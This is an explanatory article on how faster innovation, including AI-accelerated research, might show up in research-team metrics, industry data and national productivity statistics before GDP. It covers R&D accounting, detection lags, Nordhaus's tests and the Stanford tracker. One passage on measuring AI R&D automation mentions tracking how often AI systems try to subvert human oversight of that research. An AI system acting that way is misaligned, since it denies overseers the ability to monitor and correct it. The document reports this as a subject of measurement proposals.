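# Early signs of faster innovation: what research teams would show before GDP does

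## Why faster discovery would reach GDP late

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Economists attribute much of its long-run growth to innovation, which includes new products, better versions of old ones, and cheaper ways of making both. They track the pace of innovation indirectly, mainly through labour productivity (output per hour of work) and total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. These statistics measure the last stage of a process that starts in laboratories, universities and software teams.

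Interest in the early stages of the chain from research to GDP has grown with generative AI, which researchers now use in their own work. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues found "suggestive evidence" that the technology makes research more efficient. Greater research efficiency, whatever its cause, could produce a regime shift in discovery, meaning a lasting change in how fast discoveries arrive or in how many a given research effort yields. GDP would reflect such a shift only after some years, partly because of delays in the economy and partly because of how statisticians measure research.

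### From idea to output

An idea leads to measured growth in stages. A researcher tests it, a development team turns it into a working design, and a firm puts a product on sale or changes a production process. Customers and competitors then adopt it, and eventually some workers produce more per hour.

There are rough estimates for two of these delays. Moylan and Okubo (2020), in *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts*, give the ranges US statisticians used in 1994, when they first tried to account for research and development (R&D) as an investment. A project took one to two years to complete, and its result took from one year to more than two to reach commercial use. Together, these delays mean that a result starts to earn revenue two to four years or more after the project begins. The lags differ between basic research, applied research and development.

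Faster research shortens only part of the time between starting a project and selling the product. A project might spend 18 months in the laboratory and another 24 on its way to market. If the laboratory time halved, the team would notice its speed double, but customers would get the product after 33 months instead of 42, a saving of about a fifth.

### Research productivity and the idea production function

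Research productivity is the rate of technical progress divided by the effective research effort that produces it. Growth therefore equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one generates.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) applied this to a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to roughly an eighteenth of its level then. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, put the decline at about 6.8% a year,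 which compounds to the same factor over a little more than forty years.

Economists describe the mechanism with an idea production function, an equation that relates new ideas to research effort and to existing knowledge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the usual form, which goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

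new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour and A is the stock of knowledge, or level of technology. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add; it is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how much harder past progress makes the next step. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. Whenever β is above zero, each advance in A lowers the growth rate, and the research workforce has to grow to offset this.

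The chip figures cover about 21 doublings in forty-odd years, during which the number of researchers rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, β is near 0.2.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as one from the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, and unsurprisingly takes more people. This is a fair objection to the word "harder". But GDP growth is measured as a percentage, and chips must keep doubling at a steady rate to contribute a steady percentage, so the ratio that Bloom and colleagues chose is the relevant one for growth.

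Their result also provides a baseline for detecting a shift. In a field where research productivity has fallen by several per cent a year for decades, even a few years without a decline would already be a break with the past. A rising count of discoveries is, by itself, weak evidence that research has become more productive, because the chip industry achieved steady progress for decades by hiring more researchers.

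### Three patterns of faster progress

Faster discovery can mean three different things, with very different consequences for growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an earlier and longer version of their article, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) sort inventions into three types, represented by the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

The light bulb gave productivity a one-off gain by making nearly all indoor work easier and safer. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. The extra growth stopped once everybody had it, though output per hour stayed higher for good. The equivalent in research is a burst of discoveries. A new tool brings a stock of results within reach, teams collect them over a year or two, and the rate of discovery falls back to what it was.

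Some inventions permanently raise the rate of discovery. The compound microscope did this by changing how scientists work, and it kept yielding discoveries for as long as they used it. Baily and colleagues class it as an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that lowers the cost of research. The electric dynamo also had long-lasting effects, because it kept improving and prompted further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The result was a series of one-time productivity gains like the one from the light bulb.

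Even a lasting gain of this kind can look temporary in growth figures. Suppose a tool permanently doubled the yield of every chip researcher. The industry's rate of progress would double at once, but the stock of knowledge would also grow faster, so new ideas would become harder to find sooner. With β at 0.2, λ at 1 and the number of researchers still growing 6.8% a year, the equation above implies that half of the extra growth would be gone after about six years and three-quarters after about thirteen. The technology would still end up at about 30 times the level it would have reached without the tool.

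Acceleration is **self-sustaining** when progress keeps speeding up even after outside inputs such as staff and computing power stop growing. This happens if each improvement speeds up the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. AI is the obvious candidate because better AI can help build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues stress that automating AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because diminishing returns could outweigh the gains or some input that AI cannot supply could become the bottleneck. Acceleration that becomes self-sustaining may also not stay that way.

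These patterns look much alike in their first months because each starts with people getting more done than they used to. Telling them apart takes time and data on both what went into the research and what came out of it.

### Four classes of indicator

The available signals fall into four classes, by their place in the chain.

| Class | Examples | What else could raise the number |
|---|---|---|
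| Inputs | Research staff, R&D budgets, compute (the computing power for training AI models, running experiments and running finished models) | A bigger budget that buys the same progress per dollar |
| Process | Cycle time (from starting a step or project to having its result), iteration rate (experiments, designs or versions per unit of time) | Smaller steps, easier projects, results that queue for the next stage |
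| Research outputs | Proved theorems, drug candidates, working software, papers, patents | More staff, lower quality, new publishing habits |
| Economic results | Sales of new products, labour productivity, TFP, GDP | A business-cycle upswing, an investment boom |

A team can read its process indicators within days or weeks. Research outputs take months or years to appear and often longer to judge. Economic results come last but are closest to what most people ultimately care about. None of these three kinds of indicator measures research productivity by itself, because productivity is the ratio of outputs to inputs. An observer who sees only outputs or only inputs can easily mistake higher spending for better research.

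### Slow adoption and the productivity J-curve

Electricity is the standard example of how slow the last steps from discovery to GDP can be. Sytsma (2025) describes its history in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organisation RAND. Factories could buy electric motors and lighting in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same factory layout. The gains came when firms redesigned the factory floor to take advantage of electricity, which could power any machine in any position.

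The productivity gains from computers also came late. Businesses invested heavily in computers through the 1970s and 1980s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth did not surge until the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Generative AI has spread quickly by these standards, but unevenly. Baily and colleagues compare two surveys of firms. The US Census Bureau, which samples 200,000 firms, very few of them large corporations, found that about 17% used AI of any kind in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents come heavily from large corporations, found that 88% did in November 2025. In a Gallup poll in late 2025, half of US workers said they had used AI at work, and 13% said they used it daily. At these levels of use, AI has not yet reorganised many workplaces.

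Reorganising a firm around a new technology can lower measured productivity at first. A firm of 100 people might take ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes. If sales fall by 10% while hours worked stay the same, output per hour also falls by 10%. The new processes are valuable, but the firm never sells them and the national accounts do not record them as output. Some years later, the new processes start to raise output and productivity climbs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the dip and rise it makes on a chart.

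Sytsma illustrates the accounting problem with two firms. One spends $100 million on a factory, which the accounts record as an investment. The other spends $100 million on developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, and the accounts record much of that as an operating cost. In the United States, however, the official accounts treat software and R&D as investment, so they would count a good part of the spending on the model. They would not count the redesign and retraining as investment, although the gains from electricity came from redesign.

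A dip in productivity is thus equally consistent with a coming boom and with a technology that disappoints, and nobody can tell from the dip alone which will follow.

### How national accounts value research

Accounting rules make it unlikely that faster discovery would show up first in the R&D line of the national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, has counted R&D as investment only since 2013. Before that, it treated business R&D as a running expense, like electricity. BEA (2024) puts private R&D investment at $765.4 billion for 2023, close to 3% of the economy.

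Most research is never sold, so it has no market price to enter in GDP. BEA instead measures investment in R&D as the sum of its production costs, according to *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the agency's methods handbook. These costs include wages, materials and an allowance for the capital that the laboratory uses. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes an exception for research that one organisation buys from another, which BEA values at market prices. The paper's figures imply that in-house work made up 55% of business R&D investment in 2007 and 45% in 2009, so the exception covers about half of the total. But the underlying survey records only costs, so BEA estimates even these market prices by adding the typical profit margin of a wider group of professional and technical services.

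If a laboratory with a budget of $10 million makes five discoveries one year and ten the next, BEA would record $10 million of investment in both years. If the laboratory instead used its new speed to make the same five discoveries for $5 million, its recorded investment would halve and GDP would fall, unless somebody spent the savings elsewhere. If a company doubled its research spending and discovered nothing more, GDP would rise.

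In principle, adjusting for inflation might fix this. If statisticians knew that the price of a discovery had halved, they could divide the research budget by the lower price and get twice the real output. They do something close to this for computers, but they have no such price for R&D. The simplest substitute is an index of research costs. Moylan and Okubo point out that this makes real output grow at the same rate as real inputs by definition, so measured productivity growth in research is zero regardless of what happens in the laboratories.

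BEA knew this, and in a trial account in 2006 it compared a pure cost index with three alternatives that allowed for productivity growth. R&D accounted for 2.2% of real GDP growth between 1959 and 2002 with the cost index, and 4.7% with an index based on the prices of research-intensive products such as chemicals, computers and aircraft. (The variants also differed in their assumptions about depreciation and returns, so the price index explains only part of the gap.) In 2013 BEA adopted a compromise for the official accounts, an index of research costs with a productivity adjustment, and the 2019 handbook keeps that rule. The adjustment removes the assumption of zero productivity growth, but it cannot pick up a sudden change in what laboratories discover because BEA has no measure of discoveries.

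The R&D price index shows no sign of cheaper discovery. FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series for R&D prices, from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, rose from 113.1 in 2021 to 123.9 in 2025, with 2017 as 100. It rose 3.6% in 2025 alone. If the laboratory with a constant $10 million budget doubled its discoveries while the index rose that much, its real investment would still fall by 3.5%. The index mainly tracks the cost of researchers and their materials, so its rise is not evidence against faster discovery.

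The first quarterly figures are weaker still. BEA says it fills in business R&D in the advance estimate of GDP by "judgmental trend", meaning that its staff extend the recent trend, so this part of the estimate cannot show a break in it. Company accounts and survey receipts replace this guess in the second and third estimates, and the annual figures rest on surveys by the National Science Foundation.

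The national accounts mostly record research at its cost when it happens and pick up its benefits later. When research succeeds, the firm that paid for it earns higher profits, which GDP includes. Other firms copy and build on the result, which raises TFP. GDP can still miss some of the benefit, because price statistics handle new products and quality improvements poorly, and free digital services hardly enter GDP at all.

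### How many years a real change needs to stand out

Suppose faster discovery has already raised annual productivity growth across the whole economy by half a percentage point, permanently. The gain would be very large over a generation but hard to see in the yearly figures, because productivity growth jumps around with recessions, recoveries and measurement error.

Assume, for illustration, that annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points around its mean. The average over n years is steadier than a single year, and its standard error is 1.3 divided by the square root of n. A common rule of thumb asks a change to exceed two standard errors before anyone calls it real. Setting 0.5 equal to 2 × 1.3 / √n and solving for n gives

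n = (2 × 1.3 / 0.5)² ≈ 27 years.

The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that the old average is known exactly. The wait is longer if good and bad years come in runs, and shorter if slumps tend to end in rebounds. Having to estimate the old average from an equally long stretch of earlier data doubles the wait to about 54 years. The wait also depends on the figure of 1.3. Using 1.0 instead would shorten it to 16 years, and using 1.5 would lengthen it to 36.

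The size of the change matters most, because halving it quadruples the time needed to detect it. Sytsma cites an expectation that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040. Detecting a 1.5-point rise would take three years of data, while a 0.1-point rise would take almost seven centuries. Somebody willing to act on weaker evidence, at one standard error instead of two, could spot the half-point rise after about seven years, but would get a false alarm roughly one time in six. All of these periods start when growth picks up, after the years spent on development and adoption.

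## The view that economic data should decide

Some economists would judge an innovation boom by national productivity figures, even though faster discovery could take decades to stand out in them. They think a boom is real once people produce and earn more, and that counts of experiments or benchmark scores can't establish this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a monthly scoreboard of AI's effect on the US economy, follows this approach by covering direct measures of economic impact and leaving out "more leading, speculative indicators".

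Economic data are attractive mainly because they weight each advance by what people pay for it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, points out that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. TFP growth nevertheless peaked in the 1950s and then slowed, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, which did not get cheaper nearly as fast. If a product that takes 2% of household spending falls in price by 90%, households can buy what they bought before for only 1.8% less.

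Economic series also have long histories. Nordhaus could compare TFP growth decade by decade from 1890, which gives a good idea of how much it normally varies. AI benchmarks are recent, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that models quickly reached top scores on the early ones.

An AI company would also find it hard to inflate these figures. It can choose which of its internal speed-ups to publish, but statistical agencies compile output and hours from sources that cover the whole economy. This makes productivity a natural way to settle disputes. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and is optimistic about productivity, has bet Robert Gordon $400 on this decade's productivity growth. Gordon argues that fundamental inventions have become rarer. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025)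 quotes Brynjolfsson as calling the wager "more of a reputational bet".

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked what an economy would look like on its way to a "singularity", which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his model, firms produce with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. Output then grows as follows:

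growth of output = s × (growth of capital + growth of its efficiency) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

Suppose that capital and its efficiency together grow by 10% a year and labour by 1%. Output grows by 4.6% a year if capital's share of national income is 40%, and by 8.2% if it is 80%. The extra output pays for more capital, so capital grows faster too, and output growth keeps rising.

Whether s rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when capital gets cheaper. If it is above one, firms spend a larger share of their costs on computers as computers get cheaper. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and the slow-growing input eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows. Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for measurement error.

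| What Nordhaus looked for | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution above one | Capital can take over production only if it can replace labour | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | This is the acceleration itself | Negative: TFP grew 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its peak |
| A rising capital share of income | More income goes to the input that does more of the work | Positive: up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
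| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Firms accumulate cheap information capital | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Information capital displaces other kinds | Positive, but slow |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology | Improvements in computing that statisticians miss would surface in the industries that use it | Negative up to 2014 |

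Nordhaus then projected the two positive trends forward. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. On the trend since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity is "not near". A journal published the final version of the paper in 2021.

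Newer data hardly change the first of these dates. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 53.0% in that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the rest is counted as capital income, as Nordhaus did, capital's share is 47%. If that share grew at his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, shortly before 2100. The record low for labour is therefore roughly what his trend implied.

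The weak part is the straight-line projection, because a process that speeds up will outpace any such projection from its slow early years. Nordhaus also admitted that on the decisive elasticity the data "speak softly if at all". The estimates come from decades when machines could do only a narrow range of mental work, so they reveal little about machines that could do most of it. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that it relies on fairly little, short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that economics offers no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. These objections apply to the forecast, but the tests can still show whether an acceleration has already reached the economy.

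### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a running scoreboard, and the Stanford lab launched one in June 2026. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It kept three of his tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share.

It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity growth because nobody publishes it regularly. Its objection to the capital–output ratio is more fundamental. If machines drive growth, each unit of capital should eventually produce more, so the ratio could fall when Nordhaus expected it to rise. His own equations support this objection, since in their limiting case output per unit of capital grows without end, and the ratio rises only if a better machine counts as more capital.

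The three tests the lab kept account for five of the tracker's 12 indicators, because three series cover information capital. It added the other seven. The least familiar addition is the network-adjusted capital share, the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. At 100%, machines would make the product, and the machines that make it, without any paid labour.

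| Indicator | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real interest rate | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
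| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral for the June reading, which it dates to May. By 1 July, the counts were two strong, four mild and six neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either reading.

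The lab rates every indicator by a fixed procedure. It fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for runs of good and bad years. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 to see how far the series might stray from the trend by chance. If the latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, the lab counts it as strong evidence of a transformation. An average from the 80th up to the 95th percentile is mild evidence, one at or below the 20th is evidence against a transformation, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral. Because mild evidence starts at the 80th percentile, an indicator in which nothing has changed still has about a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong rating.

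The simulations hold the share flat at its 2010 level instead of extending the old trend, a less obvious choice that matters more. Suppose a share was 40% in 2010 and has kept rising by 0.3 points a year, as it did before. By 2026 it has reached 44.8%. If the simulations centre on 40% with a standard deviation of 2 points, their 95th percentile is 43.3%, so the tracker reports strong evidence even though the trend has not changed.

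The lab chose this rule because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. It gave strong ratings to two measures, the capital share and the share of software and R&D, and it describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. Nordhaus had found the capital share rising since 1990, and he cited analysts who attributed much of the increase to housing or mismeasurement. So neither series can show that a change began when current AI arrived.

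The neutral ratings are weak evidence against a regime shift in discovery. The lab is looking for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in far less time. A regime shift could fall well short of that and still matter a great deal. If it added half a percentage point to annual growth, the three growth indicators could stay neutral for years.

### Interest rates as an early signal

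The only rating that changed in July belonged to the real interest rate, the most forward-looking of the 12 indicators. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Textbook models write this as

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% lifts the interest rate from 3% to 6%. More productive machines have a similar effect, because firms will pay more to borrow the money for them. The Stanford lab measures the rate by the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds.

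In principle, interest rates could give years of warning, but they also respond to government borrowing, central-bank policy and how much an ageing population saves. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up whether or not the data centres ever pay off. Economists also disagree about which way rates would move. In Nordhaus's 2017 draft, real interest rates fall to zero as superintelligent machines accumulate, which is hard to reconcile with his equations, where each unit of capital becomes ever more productive.

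Even a rise in interest rates that clearly came from optimism about AI would only show what investors believe. Investors base those beliefs partly on benchmark scores and company announcements, so the bond market is a poor independent check on either. The lab itself describes current rates as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

### The dispute over recent US productivity

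US labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

These figures continue to be revised after publication. In March 2025 the official growth rate for 2024 was 2.7%. BLS has since raised it to 3.2%, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet (*W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, 2026). The revision is as large as the half-point rise in growth that would take about 27 years to confirm.

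Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the pickup. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and persistent effects later.

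An analysis in Mint (2026) lists other possible causes, including tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment, both of which remove less productive jobs from the average. It also roughly estimates AI's contribution. The share of working hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and studies of real workplaces find average gains of 15–30%. Multiplying the extra 1.6% of hours by those gains yields roughly 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth. The analysis describes this estimate as almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

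AI investment can also raise GDP before the resulting products have made anyone more productive. Mint cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that data centres and related spending produced some 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The estimate does not deduct imported equipment, and Soto and colleagues find that imports offset much of the boost in some quarters. Still, it qualifies the claim that economic data are hard to inflate, because several AI companies together can raise GDP by spending heavily, even though none can do so through publicity alone.

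Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, are much more positive. They credit software and software R&D with half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and with half of its acceleration relative to the previous five years. An earlier, longer version (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) shows the contribution rising from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points a year. A little over a third of that 1.0 point came from TFP growth in the industries that write software, which make up about 6% of nonfarm business. The rest came from firms across the economy using more software capital per hour of work.

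The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Carollo and colleagues look at what generative AI has done. Bontadini and colleagues treat all software as a reflection of AI and start counting in 2017, the year researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models and five years before ChatGPT. They acknowledge that tying the acceleration to advances in AI would take further research. Software may well have driven half of recent growth while generative AI drove little of it.

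Their method also does not easily separate better research from more research. Roughly half of the gain from using software capital comes from accumulated software R&D, which the national accounts value largely at cost. If firms doubled their spending on software R&D and learned nothing from it, the calculation would still attribute more growth to that R&D, and measured TFP would be correspondingly lower.

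Nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The survey covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and ran from November 2025 to January 2026. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. An executive could easily overlook a gain of 1%, so the answers do not rule out small effects, but they make it unlikely that AI had transformed many firms by early 2026.

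### Why industry data sit in between

Industry statistics avoid some weaknesses of both company anecdotes and national totals. A programmer who writes code 10% faster may add nothing to the firm's output if testing or sales is the bottleneck. Output per hour for a whole industry includes those later steps, as well as failed projects and firms that gained nothing.

A change in one industry is also easier to detect in that industry's data than in the national average. Suppose productivity growth rises by 5 percentage points in an industry that produces 6% of national output, which adds 0.3 points to national growth. If the industry's growth rate has a standard deviation of 4 points, the increase would reach two standard errors after about three years of data. In the national figures, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, that would take about 75 years.

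Soto and colleagues sort US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services are the most exposed, while the least exposed group includes construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be early evidence that AI is affecting productivity, although exposed industries might have pulled ahead for other reasons.

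FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per worker in the sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% in the whole economy. But the sector's output per worker was already growing much faster, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010 against 1.2% for the whole economy. Both recent figures are about 1.8 times their long-run averages, so the sector's growth rate rose by more percentage points (6 against 1) but by no more in proportion to its past.

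The sector also includes data centres, where output per worker can jump simply because companies install more servers. It employs only 1.8% of US workers, and one year is a short record. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on whether the pattern of gains across sectors points to technology at all.

Industry output is hard to measure too. Statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. When a bank or a hospital buys AI services, some of the benefit may appear in its industry's figures instead of the developer's. And faster research still raises an industry's output only once the results become products.

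## The view that the research process shows a shift first

Faster research changes a team's records long before it changes an industry's output. A laboratory that cuts its typical experiment from six days to three can see the difference in its computer logs within a week or two, before it has a result worth publishing. This view appeals especially to people who study AI companies, where research could speed up a great deal before outsiders noticed.

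### The chip industry's shorter cycle

The best-known precedent comes from semiconductors in the 1990s. Chipmakers advance in generations, each of which shrinks the smallest component on a chip. When the industry drew up its first technology roadmap in 1992, a generation had lasted three years since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The smallest features measured 500 nanometres in 1992 and 350 in 1995. At the smaller size a component takes up about half the area, so each generation roughly doubles the number that fit on a chip. If each generation still doubles that number, shortening the cycle from three years to two raises its annual growth rate by more than half, from 26% to 41%.

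Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, argued that chip prices fell faster because the chip industry switched to a two-year cycle in 1995. Computers became cheaper as a result, and firms bought many more of them. In his account, a larger contribution from capital added nearly a percentage point to US growth after 1995, and information technology accounted for more than half of that. The industries that make the technology also supplied about half of the pickup in productivity growth.

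The order of events is less clear than this chain suggests, because the evidence does not establish whether the shorter cycle or the faster fall in chip prices came first. Jorgenson himself dates the faster fall in prices to 1994, a year before the new cycle. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, tested the price trends for breaks and found them in the second quarter of 1994 for microprocessors and the last quarter of 1995 for memory chips. They also found convincing evidence that the cycle had become shorter, but could date the change only to between 1993 and 1998.

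Economists also dispute how much of the price fall came from technology. Microprocessor prices fell 30% a year between 1988 and 1994, and 63% a year between 1994 and 2001. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute a notable part of the difference to changes in profit margins, and cite earlier work that points to tougher competition between Intel and AMD. Jorgenson attributed the shorter cycle itself to competition, but conceded that no existing model of the chip market explained it.

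The years after 2001 make a better case for watching the process. Overall chip prices had been falling by about 45% a year since 1994, and the decline then slowed to about 28%. Aizcorbe and colleagues found no sign that the technology had slowed too, and as of 2004 the industry was still on its faster cycle. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) later reported that chip technology had kept advancing rapidly, and that the official price index for microprocessors may have substantially understated how fast prices were falling. It also found that information technology no longer boosted productivity as much as it had between 1995 and 2004. The cycle was therefore a better guide than prices to progress in chips, but it could not have shown how long the economic benefit would last.

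### Why a team's logs give an answer sooner

Chip generations provide only one data point every two or three years, which is partly why the date of the change is so uncertain. A research team that finishes several experiments a day collects more data points in a month than the chip industry has in its history.

If a team averages four experiments a day, with a standard deviation of two, and its average rises to five, the change would stand out after (2 × 2 / 1)² = 16 working days. This uses the same rule and assumptions that gave 27 years for a half-point rise in productivity growth. The calculation covers only the pace of experiments, and a faster pace may not lead to more discoveries.

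Most of the proposals for what to measure come from people worried about AI systems speeding up AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, four of which concern only human oversight of that research, such as how often AI systems try to subvert it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. They suggest seven signs to look for inside AI companies:

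- how a company divides its research spending
- which research staff it hires and lays off
- how large and difficult the tasks are that it hands to AI
- what work is left for its human researchers
- how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how fast its training methods improve
- what its researchers say about working with AI

Both groups warn that measures of this kind may lag behind what AI can do, because a model has to be capable of a task before a company hands it over. The measures should still change well before sales and GDP do.

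| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Expected change if AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Start and finish times in job logs | Falls |
| Iteration rate | Count of finished experiments per day or week | Rises |
| Researchers' use of time | Software that classifies activity on the screen | Moves towards directing and checking AI |
| Headcount | Personnel records, or public profiles on LinkedIn | Falls, but possibly only late |
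| Division of compute | Labels on computing jobs | Moves towards AI models that work inside the company |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Company accounts | Rises |
| Task success | Benchmarks, or reviews of work handed to AI | Rises for tasks of a given difficulty |
| Human interventions | Logs of corrections and approvals | Fall for tasks of a given length |

The 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose mainly cover how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the work goes. The list omits cycle time and iteration rate, the most direct measures of speed.

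### Cycle time and iteration rate

It is tempting to treat cycle time and iteration rate as the same thing, since a team that gets each answer sooner can run more experiments. They can also move in opposite directions. The link between them is Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961:

cycle time = work in progress / completion rate

A team with 20 experiments open that finishes 4 a day has a cycle time of 20 / 4 = 5 days. Suppose it then gets AI agents that write the code for experiments. It now has 60 open and finishes 10 a day, so its cycle time is 60 / 10 = 6 days. The iteration rate has risen by a factor of 2.5, but each experiment takes a day longer.

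Whether the team is better off depends on whether its experiments build on each other. Over 30 days it finishes 300 experiments instead of 120, a large gain if it is screening unrelated ideas. But a line of research in which each experiment depends on the previous result gets through only five steps in that time instead of six. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts have to work step by step. If the team could keep finishing 10 experiments a day with only 50 open at once, each would take five days again.

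Little's law concerns long-run averages and assumes that the number of open experiments is not steadily growing. If the team opens 12 experiments a day and finishes 10, the backlog grows by two a day, and experiments opened today will take longer than those just finished. Average cycle times can also look too short in the first weeks after a change, because only the quick experiments have finished. Grouping experiments by start date and counting the unfinished and abandoned ones avoids most of this problem.

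Iteration rate is easier to inflate. A team can split one experiment into five smaller ones, or run many variations that nobody looks at. Even when a team counts honestly, the total depends on what it calls an iteration. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and one expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex method working, which could count as five iterations or one.

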